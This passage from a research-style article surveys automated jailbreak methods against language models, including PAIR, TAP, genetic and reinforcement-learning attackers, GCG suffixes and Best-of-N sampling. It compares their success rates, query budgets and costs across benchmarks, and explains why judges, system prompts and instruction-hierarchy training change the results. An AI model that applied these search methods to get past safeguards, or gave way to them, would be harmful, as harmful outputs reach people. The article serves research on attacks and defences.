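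When a language model runs the search, it can use the text of the reply as feedback. In the umbrella example, the assistant might answer that it has to end with "Enjoy your meal" because it is giving cooking advice. The language model can read that explanation, which a program that keeps only a score of 0 would lose, and try a question that isn't about cooking.

PAIR needs far fewer queries than the searches over tokens. By default, it runs 30 separate conversations of up to three attempts each, or at most 90 queries per request. Chao and colleagues found that many short conversations generally worked better than a few long ones, so much of PAIR's success seems to come from trying many different openings.

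| Target | Requests answered | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | None succeeded |

The right-hand column covers only the requests on which PAIR succeeded, so it understates an attacker's total effort. Query counts also leave out the cost of running the attacker model. *All in How You Ask for It* notes that PAIR's prompts are unnaturally long and that the attacker model has to process a growing record of earlier attempts. Even so, a successful attack on Vicuna cost less than three cents on average.

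*Tree of Attacks* (2023) extends PAIR with a method called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). The attacker model writes several revisions of each prompt, which form the branches of a tree. A language model removes any that have drifted from the original goal before they reach the target. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds on TAP, describes the next step as a beam search, in which an evaluator scores each reply from 0 to 10 and only a fixed number of the best prompts advance to the next round. PAIR is the special case with one revision per prompt and no pruning. In the *Tree of Attacks* experiments, branching increased the success rate and pruning reduced the number of queries.

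Nasr and colleagues combined this approach with genetic search in 2025. A language model generates new attacks from a selection of earlier ones, the target's outputs and a critic model's scores from 1 to 10. The program stores the best candidates of different lengths and styles separately, so that one early success can't dominate the pool. The researchers allowed 800 queries for each task, but progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200. They tried two versions of the algorithm and concluded that the choice mattered little.

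### Reinforcement learning and variational methods

In PAIR and TAP, the attacker model's weights stay fixed, and it improves only by reading about its previous attempts. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's weights, making it more likely to write the kinds of prompt that earned high rewards.

Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model. In each session, the attacker made up to five attempts and received a score and the target's output after each one. Its best attempt determined the session's success. They ran 32 sessions for each sample, then adjusted the attacker's weights to favour the more successful ones. For two jailbreak defences, the reward combined a safety classifier's score with a measure of the probability the target model assigned to the desired harmful text. Their version therefore needed probabilities from the target, although reinforcement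 learning can in principle work from text alone.

The attacker model sometimes improved suddenly. Against Data Sentinel, a defence that detects prompt injections, it did badly until, partway through training, it found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly improved them. Stopping the test early would have made the defence look strong.

RL-JACK, a 2024 method by Chen, Nie and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning only to choose among several ways of rewriting a prompt. A separate language model does the rewriting.

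Variational methods aim to learn a distribution of successful prompts instead of finding one at a time. In VERA (2025), Lochab, Yan and colleagues train an attacker model to write prompts that a judge is likely to accept and that resemble ordinary text. The training objective also rewards variety to discourage repeated prompts. The model must be trained first, but it can then generate many different prompts without a new search for each. This would help someone whose best prompt had just been blocked.

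### Repeated random variation

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that makes random changes to a request, such as altering its capitalisation, and sends each version to the model until one gets a harmful answer. Failed attempts don't influence later ones, so the method needs only a judge that can recognise success.

It relies on the fact that models don't behave in exactly the same way every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

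1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If each attempt has a probability *q* = 0.1% of succeeding, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts aren't fully independent and *q* varies between requests. If *q* is zero for a request, more attempts won't help. Still, a refusal rate measured with one attempt per question is a poor guide to how well a model resists an attacker who can make thousands.

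### GCG, the white-box relative

The best-known meaningless suffixes come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that does look inside a model. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The attacker runs an open model and tries to raise the probability that its reply begins by agreeing to the request.

At each step, GCG calculates the gradient for the suffix's tokens. The gradient is only a rough guide, so GCG uses it just to list promising replacements. It then runs the model on a batch of them and keeps the best. GCG takes 500 steps with 512 candidates each, which makes 256,000 queries. All of them go to the attacker's own copy of the model, so no company can count or block them.

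To attack a closed model, the attacker sends it the finished suffix and hopes the attack transfers. To improve the odds, Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix over many requests and more than one open model. But transfer is unreliable. Chao and colleagues found that suffixes built on Vicuna worked on 57% of requests with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but only 4% with GPT-4.

### Why some attacks are gibberish and others are fluent

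The suffixes from GCG and genetic search mix fragments of words, code and several languages, while PAIR's prompts look like something a person might have written. This difference depends largely on the feedback available to each method.

| Method | What it changes | Feedback | Queries | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Tokens in a suffix | Gradients and probabilities | About 256,000, on an open model | Gibberish |
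| Random search | Tokens in a suffix | Probabilities | Up to 10,000 per run | Gibberish after a readable template |
| Genetic search (Lapid and colleagues) | Tokens in a suffix | Similarity of the reply to a target text | 50,000 to 150,000 for a universal suffix | Gibberish |
| GPTFuzzer | A whole template | Yes or no | Up to 500 per question | Fluent |
| PAIR | A whole prompt | The reply and a verdict | Up to 90 per request | Fluent |

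A search that replaces one token at a time needs a score that changes when a single token changes, and the model's output probabilities do this well. The score doesn't reward good grammar, and only a tiny fraction of possible token sequences make sense, so the search nearly always ends up with nonsense.

When an attacker sees only a reply or a verdict, most single-token changes make no visible difference. Nasr and colleagues note that a simple success-or-failure score effectively makes the search random. The attacker does better to make large changes that each have a reasonable chance of working. Language models are good at producing such changes, which they write in sentences.

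Lapid and colleagues' method is an exception because it receives only text from the model but produces gibberish. This works because it converts each reply into a finely graded similarity score and uses tens of thousands of queries to optimise that score. With enough queries, an attack can succeed on even poorer feedback. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks against classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, using about 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively.

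The kind of text an attack produces also affects how a defender can respond. Lapid and colleagues acknowledge that their suffixes could be detected by another language model or by a filter that measures perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity, so the same filter would miss most of PAIR's prompts. An attacker can also add fluency to the search objective. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a genetic algorithm that recombines fragments of sentences, and a version of GCG that favours predictable text. Both methods restrict the search somewhat to produce prompts that are harder to spot.

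## Which kind of attack succeeds more often?

Papers that propose optimisation attacks often state that these attacks succeed more often than hand-crafted ones. *TAO-Attack* (2026), for example, makes this claim about optimisation methods in general. The broadest comparison of older attacks only partly supports the claim. The most successful method it tested combined a handwritten template with a search, while popular human-written prompts beat most of the searches on some models and failed completely on others. The ranking also depends on the target's defences, the number of attempts and the judge.

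### Seventeen attacks on models from 2023 and 2024

Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions spread evenly over 16 categories. The models ranged from Vicuna and Llama 2, both from 2023, to DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, so the success rates are for older models. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, counting a success only if a response went beyond restating the question, supplied what the attacker wanted and contained some of the requested content. On a sample of 640 responses, its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 94.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a simple search for stock phrases.

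The table shows 10 of the attacks. Prompt Guard is a small classifier from Meta that looks for jailbreak prompts.

| Attack | Category | Average, no defence | Llama 3, no defence | Average with Prompt Guard | Average with all eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM persona | Human-based | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Developer Mode v2 | Human-based | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | Obfuscation-based | 16% | 0% | 16% | 2% |
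| DrAttack | Obfuscation-based | 63% | 35% | 57% | 36% |
| GPTFuzzer | Heuristic-based | 58% | 31% | 1% | 0% |
| Template with random search | Heuristic-based | 87% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG (open models only) | Feedback-based | 57% | 51% | 12% | 2% |
| PAIR | Feedback-based | 64% | 46% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | Feedback-based | 65% | 47% | 59% | 19% |
| MasterKey | Fine-tuning-based | 56% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
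| Question sent unchanged | None | 42% | 39% | Not reported | Not reported |

The last row is the baseline for the others. Without any attack, the models answered 42% of the questions, because the set included many that they didn't treat as harmful. They answered 94% of the questions about failing to disclose the use of AI, but only 3% of those about illegal activities. Averaged over all the attacks, success on illegal activities rose to 42%, while success on the disclosure questions fell to 67%. An attack can therefore make a model refuse mild questions it would otherwise have answered, and still be useful to someone with a more dangerous question.

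The human-written prompts gave the most extreme results. AIM succeeded on 99% of questions with Vicuna and GPT-3.5 and on all of them with DeepSeek-V3. It succeeded on none with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, although both models answered 39% of the same questions when asked without a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues suggest that the Llama models had learned to recognise such prompts and refused them regardless of the question.

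The most successful attack overall was the method of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which adds a suffix found by random search to a handwritten template. It reached 88% on Llama 3 and 55% on Llama 3.1, the highest rate of any attack on either model. GPTFuzzer and MasterKey also started from existing jailbreaks but reached only 31% and 7% on Llama 3, so starting from human writing wasn't enough to guarantee a high success rate. The random search attack used templates and strategies customised for particular models, so some of its success is due to the people who wrote them.

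On Llama 3.1, even this attack did worse than a plain Zulu translation on questions about terrorism. Its prompts always contain the original question, and Chu and colleagues think the model may have had extra protection triggered by particular English phrases, which the translation would avoid.

PAIR and TAP, in which a language model rewrites the prompt, were steadier, with success rates of at least 40% on every model. This steadiness is less impressive because on Llama 3 their rates were only seven or eight percentage points above the rate for unchanged questions.

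GCG's average isn't directly comparable with those of the other attacks, because GCG needs gradients and Chu and colleagues could run it only on the five models they hosted themselves. On those five models, GCG and TAP each average 57%, PAIR 53%, and AIM 41%. AIM's average across all the models is 62%, so its apparent lead over GCG comes entirely from the closed models.

The attacks also got different numbers of attempts. A fixed prompt such as AIM got one response per question, while most searches could revise their prompt up to 50 times and GCG ran for 500 steps. The searches also took much longer than copying a prompt, which needs almost no preparation. GCG took an average of 36 hours to get through the 160 questions on one model, and GPTFuzzer took less than six.

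### What the defences stopped

Chu and colleagues then added eight defences, separately and all together. One was a reminder to the model to behave responsibly, and another was a filter that rejects text with high perplexity. The rest checked the messages for harmful content or signs of a jailbreak.

Prompt Guard reduced the random-search attack's success rate from 87% to 0%, and had almost the same effect on every other attack that began with a known jailbreak. Prompts derived from the same few sources resemble each other, which makes them easy for a classifier to learn to recognise. PAIR and TAP write new prompts for each question, and their success rates fell by only six to eight percentage points.

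The perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 57% to 9% and that of Zulu translations from 30% to 4%. The random-search attack also produces a meaningless suffix, but the filter had no effect on it, probably because the long readable template before the suffix keeps the perplexity of the whole prompt low.

With all eight defences in place, the success rate of attacks based on human seeds fell to zero. DrAttack succeeded most often, at 36%. It breaks the question into fragments and replaces words with harmless-looking synonyms, using other language models to choose the synonyms and check the results. Chu and colleagues class it as obfuscation, but it has as much in common with the automated methods as with Base64, which fell to 2%.

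The defences therefore reversed much of the ranking. The random search would be the best choice against an undefended model, but DrAttack or TAP would do better against all eight defences. The tests used standard versions of each attack, however, so the zeros don't show how well an attack adapted to the defences would do.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested hosted models with their production safeguards, using the 1,000 random and 500 expert combinations of known techniques described earlier. The requests covered five threat domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

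Running every jailbreak on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the researchers tested them in three rounds. A jailbreak first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The researchers then ran the remaining jailbreaks on all 72 requests in the domain and counted those that succeeded on at least 75% as universal for that model and domain.

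| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's jailbreaks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. The random combinations included many techniques that contributed nothing or lowered the success rate. The expert mostly knew to leave these out and relied on a small set that usually helped.

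Both approaches tended to do best on the same combinations of model and domain. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models with the five domains, the rank correlation between the two approaches' success rates was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and didn't find different ones.

The true number of universal jailbreaks may be higher, because the automatic judges missed almost a quarter of real successes. A jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average and would not count as universal.

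Some of the differences between models seem to come from filters outside the model. When the researchers sent the requests without a jailbreak, the interface for Claude Fable 5 rejected all of them before the model generated a reply. OpenAI's interface rejected most biological and cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but passed nearly all the chemical ones to the model, which refused them. The interfaces for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 rejected more than 80% of biological requests and far fewer in the other domains. Biology was also the only domain in which random combinations produced no universal jailbreak for either of these two models. The test didn't isolate the filters' effect, but the pattern suggests that they helped block attacks.

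A new model version can affect attacks unevenly. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the expert's combinations included at least as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. The random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 overall.

### What the cost estimates mean

FAR.AI also reported the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It divided the amount spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain. This overstates the result, because the technical report counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none of those found for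 Grok 4.5 was universal for biology.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues made a second estimate. It assumes an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, discards it if it succeeds on fewer than half, and tests the survivors on about 100. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. In outline,

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-copies

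The correction raises the cost when the successful candidates are variations on a single idea, because ten copies of one weakness are harder to find than ten separate weaknesses. By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the screening step, the range for Grok 4.5 would be $719 to $954.

Cyber is the cheapest domain for Grok 4.5 by the simple average, at $24, but by the second estimate it is the most expensive of the four domains in which the search found anything. The order of the models, however, stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

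For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Grok 4.5 in biology, the estimate is a lower bound of about $14,200. If a share *r* of all possible combinations were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be (1 − *r*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.3%. The test therefore can't rule out that one combination in 330 is universal, and $14,200 is the estimated cost of searching that many. This bound reflects the size of the test and doesn't measure how much further each model's defences would hold. All these figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software.

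### Why the leaderboard doesn't rank optimisation attacks

Timm and colleagues excluded any method that revises an attack in response to the target, because each needs its own long search against the live model. That rules out GCG, Boundary Point Jailbreaking and, by the same definition, PAIR and the genetic searches. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress.

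The random arm of the test wasn't an optimisation attack either, so the expert's advantage shows the value of experience over chance but doesn't show whether people beat algorithms. Nasr and colleagues addressed that question by giving human competitors and automated attacks the same tasks. Similarly, the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show only that those models resisted fixed combinations of known techniques. Five months earlier, UK AISI's adaptive search had found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, though on earlier systems and with hundreds of thousands of queries.

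### How the judge changes the ranking

An attack's rank can depend on who judges whether it succeeded. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways.

Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. The second judge was a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. The third was a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, following the published instructions of a scoring scheme called StrongREJECT. It decides whether the response is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), and rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is from 1 to 5. The score is

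(1 − *r*)(*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

and a success needs more than 0.5. A response rated 4 on both scales scores 0.75 and passes, while one rated 3 on both scores exactly 0.5 and fails.

The table averages the results over the three models.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88% | 15% | 23% |
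| DeepInception, a fictional template | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| GCG | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| AutoDAN, a genetic search | 63% | 7% | 37% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| Examples of harmful answers in the prompt | 14% | 1% | 15% |

Translation into rare languages came first under keyword matching, at 96.0%, and last under Qwen3, at 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response is useless to the attacker but counts as a success under keyword matching because it contains no refusal.

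Whether hand-crafted or optimised attacks succeed more often also depends on the judge. DeepInception and GCG tie under keyword matching, GCG is well ahead under the classifier, and DeepInception is ahead under Qwen3. Strictness alone can't explain this, because the classifier counts fewer successes than Qwen3 on the fictional template but more on translations.

Any of the three columns could be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check Qwen3's verdicts against independent human labels, and two of the attacks used Qwen3 while building their prompts. When an attack produced several responses, the judges chose among them in different ways. The table covers only three small models and 50 requests, so it is much better evidence about judges than about attacks.

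### How repeated attempts add up

The formula given earlier for repeated random variation also shows why unequal budgets distort a comparison. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 400 attempts it is 98%. A paper that allows 100 attempts could therefore report a 63% success rate for the same attack that would score 1% in a paper that allows only one.

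The calculation fails when requests differ in difficulty. If half the requests have a 2% chance of succeeding per attempt and the other half never succeed, the average is still 1%, but only 43% of the requests will have succeeded after 100 attempts.

It also fails when the attempts are too similar. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compares two ways of varying a request against the same defence on Llama-3.1-8B. Code-based variations raised the success rate from 4.7% with one query to 67.0% with 100, while random character changes added only three percentage points over the same number of queries. In an adaptive attack, each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones, so the chance of success can rise as the search continues or stay low if the search gets stuck.

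Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of attempts each attack got against Vicuna. In their main test, DeepInception got one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while the rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. They then gave DeepInception five responses per request and limited the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. Running only one search also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

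Repeating a harmful request can get a harmful answer without any jailbreak. The same researchers sent Llama 2-7B each of the 50 requests 100 times, in the original wording and at a common default setting for randomness. Qwen3 judged that half the requests had received at least one harmful answer, and one researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. The figure had been zero when the model gave only one response per request. An attack that is allowed 100 attempts should therefore be compared with 100 attempts at the plain request, rather than with a single one.

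Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of 50 failed responses about 39% of the time. A judge that seems accurate on single responses can therefore badly inflate the score of a method that generates many.

### What a fair comparison needs

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that jailbreak papers often compare success rates that measure different things, such as one response per request for one method and the best of many for another. This is like calling a new treatment better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. The paper argues that success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each measures it accurately. A larger sample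 or a significance test can't fix a failure of either condition.

A fair comparison of black-box attacks first requires giving each method the same budget. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that papers usually test each method under its own settings, which leaves it unclear whether a method is more efficient or just makes more calls to the target. The budget should account for tokens as well as calls. When *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plotted success against tokens used, PAIR had a high success rate but used many more tokens than some methods with competitive results. The budget should also include human time, but published comparisons rarely count the hours spent on a template.

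A fair comparison also requires giving each attack the same access to the model. Random search came first in Chu and colleagues' ranking partly because it can use token probabilities, which many services don't return.

Researchers should score every attack with the same judge, preferably one that no attack used during its search, because the search may have exploited that judge's mistakes. They should also check the judge against human labels for each style of response, including translations and stories.

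The attacks must also be tested on similar requests. The models Chu and colleagues tested answered 42% of the questions with no attack. Grok 4.5, the most compliant of the four models in FAR.AI's main comparison, answered only 15 of 360 unmodified requests, even with ten tries at each. A 50% success rate would be a small increase over no attack on the first set and a large one on the second.

Even with all of this equal, a single success rate can mislead, because the better attack may depend on how many attempts the attacker can make. Suppose a handwritten prompt works on the first attempt for 40% of requests and never works for the rest, while a search has an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt at any request. The handwritten prompt succeeds on more requests if the attacker can make up to 50 attempts at each one, and the search succeeds on more if they can make 51 or more. Nguyen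 and colleagues recommend reporting results at several budgets because a graph of success against budget would show where the two attacks cross.

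## Why does a changed system prompt break an attack?

Attackers usually develop a jailbreak under one system prompt. Other products built on the same model use different ones, and an operator can rewrite a system prompt at any time. A different system prompt can break the attack even though the model's weights stay the same. *Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) used GPTFuzzer to find 300 jailbreaks for GPT-3.5 Turbo with no system prompt. Adding one sentence that described the model as a helpful, respectful and honest assistant left only 50 of the 300 working.

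Several causes could contribute to a result like this, and most experiments measure only their combined effect.

### The search fits its result to one context

The usual search objective doesn't reward a prompt for working under other system prompts, and many searches stop as soon as they succeed. Under the definition in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), any suffix that produces a jailbreak solves the attacker's task, so a suffix that barely gets the model to answer is as good a solution as one that would work almost anywhere.

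As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose every prompt has a refusal score, and the model refuses when it is positive. A bare request scores +4.0. A search adds a string and stops at its first success, which scores −0.2. A stronger framing of the same request scores −1.5. The operator then adds a line to the system prompt that raises every score by 0.5.

| Prompt | Old score | New score | Outcome |
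|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | +4.0 | +4.5 | Refused before and after |
| Searched string | −0.2 | +0.3 | Worked before, now fails |
| Stronger framing | −1.5 | −1.0 | Works before and after |

The string and the framing looked equally good before the change because both worked. The framing survived the change because it had a larger margin, regardless of who or what wrote it. The string would have survived too if the search had continued until it reached −1.5.

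A jailbreak that worked once can also fail by chance after the system prompt changes. Suppose a search tries many prompts that each work one time in ten. It will soon stop at one that happened to work, and that prompt will fail nine times in ten when resent, even under the same system prompt. Experiments therefore need a control in which researchers replay the jailbreaks with nothing changed.

To confirm the margin explanation, researchers would have to measure each attack prompt's score before changing the system prompt. On an open model, they could compare the probabilities of a refusal and an agreeable opening. If they could see only the model's text, they could send each prompt many times and count the refusals. They would then replay the attack prompts under many system prompts, including neutral ones, and check whether attacks with wider margins still work more often. They would also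 check whether one system prompt shifts different attacks by similar amounts, and whether searches that continue past their first success produce more durable prompts. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) takes a step in this direction with a predictive account of such shifts based on the model's internal representations.

However, strings found by search don't always depend on the exact prompt they were built for. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) used GCG to build 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, each aimed at a single request. It then tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on some requests besides their own, although the paper's example threshold for this was just 2% of requests. The experiment didn't change the system prompt, but it suggests that some strings exploit a more general weakness.

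### New text changes positions and the balance of instructions

A longer system prompt moves all the text after it further along in the model's input and gives the model more instructions to reconcile with the attacker's. If the recipe website starts requiring every answer to open with a list of ingredients, the new rule could spoil an attack that depends on dictating the opening words of the reply, even though the rule has nothing to do with safety.

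*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* reports experiments that kept the model and the attack fixed and changed only the system prompt. Ordinary system prompts unrelated to safety substantially changed how often attacks succeeded, sometimes increasing the success rate. The paper concludes that a test under one system prompt can't show how stable a model's resistance is.

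Position within the system prompt also matters. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers, called role probes, to identify from a model's internal activations which role it associates with each token. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text placed in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags, so that only the tags differed. The probes showed that the later a token appeared, the less the model represented it as system text. Inserting extra system tags did not change this.

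Ye and colleagues suggest that this explains an earlier finding that system prompts lose priority as they get longer. If the recipe website puts three pages of cooking advice before its rule about football, the model may give the rule less weight than if it came first.

### The new prompt may contradict the attack

A new system prompt can also forbid what an attack asks the model to do. Suppose a visitor gets the recipe assistant to explain the offside rule by asking it to play a football commentator, and the operator then adds a rule against playing characters. The visitor's prompt now conflicts with the system prompt, but a meaningless suffix would not, because it doesn't ask the model to play anyone.

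This can reverse the result of the earlier illustration. If the new rule adds 2.0 to the framing's score and only 0.1 to the string's, the framing rises from −1.5 to +0.5 and fails, while the string rises from −0.2 to −0.1 and still works. A wide margin therefore protects an attack only against changes that don't target it.

### Models learn to rank system instructions above user instructions

When a system prompt and a user's message conflict, developers generally want the model to follow the system prompt. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritise system messages over user messages, and user messages over text from tools such as web searches.

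To create training examples with compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise proceed.

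The researchers compared this model with a version fine-tuned without the hierarchy examples. They report that robustness improved by up to 63% in their main tests, and by up to 34% against types of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks. Explaining the ranking in a system prompt worked much less well than training, although combining the two sometimes gave the best results. The trained model also refused more often when a harmless prompt looked like a jailbreak.

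This training helps explain why one added line can defeat an attack. Wallace and colleagues note that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction, because they target refusals learned in safety training. If the recipe website's system prompt doesn't mention football, the ranking gives the model no reason to reject the visitor's trick. Once the operator adds a rule against football, the same trick conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction.

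Their jailbreak result supports this explanation less than it seems to, because the researchers put the jailbreaks in the system message, where a model following the ranking would obey them. The improvement must have come from something else, perhaps greater caution towards anything that resembles an attack.

Developers have continued this kind of training. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), even ordinary training conversations reinforce the ranking, because their replies almost always follow the system prompt. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises violations of the higher levels more heavily. It reports that earlier published methods stopped at three or four levels and penalised all violations equally.

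OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol with the help of GPT-Red, a model that searches for successful attacks. The company says that on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier. Wallace and colleagues use "direct prompt injection" to mean user messages that try to override the operator's instructions. If models keep getting better at resisting such messages, a system prompt that contradicts the attack should stop more attacks than it did in 2023, though OpenAI's benchmark doesn't measure that directly.

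### Replaying searched jailbreaks under other system prompts

The most detailed controlled test is the 2024 experiment with GPTFuzzer. The researchers tested models with no system message, a short one and a long one. The short message was the first sentence of Llama 2's default system prompt, and the long one was most of the rest, including its rules against harmful content. For each of seven models, they ran GPTFuzzer under each condition until they had 300 successful jailbreaks. They then replayed those jailbreaks, unchanged, under the other two conditions and under reworded messages of about the same length. A trained classifier judged the replies.

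The table shows the share of jailbreaks that still worked on four of the models.

| Condition during search → replay | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None → short | 17% | 31% | 92% | 95% |
| None → long | 14% | 7% | 33% | 94% |
| Short → none | 81% | 58% | 89% | 96% |
| Short → long | 38% | 14% | 57% | 97% |
| Short → reworded short | 69% | 66% | 100% | 97% |
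| Long → none | 91% | 36% | 68% | 96% |
| Long → short | 84% | 34% | 97% | 98% |
| Long → reworded long | 68% | 29% | 76% | 93% |

The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo fit the refusal-score illustration well. Jailbreaks found under the long system message had already overcome its safety rules, and 91% of them still worked when the researchers removed the message. Most jailbreaks found without a system message failed when the researchers added one.

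A higher refusal score doesn't fully explain the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. If the long message only raised that score, every jailbreak that succeeded with the message should also have succeeded without it, but only 36% did. Even fewer still worked after the long message was reworded. The rewording kept the message's meaning and approximate length, so changes of position can't explain much of that loss. The jailbreaks may have depended on the exact wording of the message, or many may have succeeded by luck. The paper's tables leave the original conditions blank, so they don't show how many jailbreaks would have failed on a second attempt with nothing changed.

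The experiment also can't show whether longer messages are safer in general, because the long message contained safety rules and the short one didn't.

GPTFuzzer found 300 jailbreaks for every model under every condition, including the long message. The long message broke most of the old jailbreaks on several models, but new searches still succeeded. It may have slowed those searches, but the paper compares success rates, not the number of queries each search needed.

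The researchers then used a genetic algorithm to search for better system messages. It started with variations of the long message and kept those that blocked the most jailbreaks from a fixed set of 200. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best message let through only 6 of 700 jailbreaks that the search hadn't used. These were still replays of old attacks, and the researchers didn't rerun GPTFuzzer against the improved messages. A defender's search can tailor a system message to old attacks, just as an attacker's search tailors a jailbreak to a system prompt.

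### Self-reminders and handwritten jailbreaks

Handwritten attacks are sensitive to the system prompt too. *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) combined 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with ten harmful instructions to make 580 fixed attacks. It tested these on four models with and without a self-reminder, which is an instruction to behave responsibly, placed before and after the user's message. It repeated each test five times.

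| Model | Success without reminder | Success with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 14% | 5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 87% | 70% |

The starting figure for ChatGPT is high partly because the researchers kept only prompts that had worked more than 20% of the time on ChatGPT without the reminder. They didn't select prompts this way for the other models.

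A reminder placed only before the user's message worked better than one placed only after it, and using both worked best. The hardest attacks to stop often had very detailed instructions or explicitly forbade the kind of warning the reminder encouraged. These explicit bans fit the idea that contradictions matter, since they directly opposed the reminder.

The reminder helped Vicuna least. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because Vicuna's developers hadn't trained it to follow human values. Changing the system message also made little difference to Vicuna in the GPTFuzzer experiment, which is consistent with this explanation. A system prompt seems to work mainly by activating behaviour the model has already learned.

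All these tests replayed fixed attacks, and a prompt-based defence that stops them may still fail against an attack designed to overcome it.

### Llama 2 with and without its default prompt

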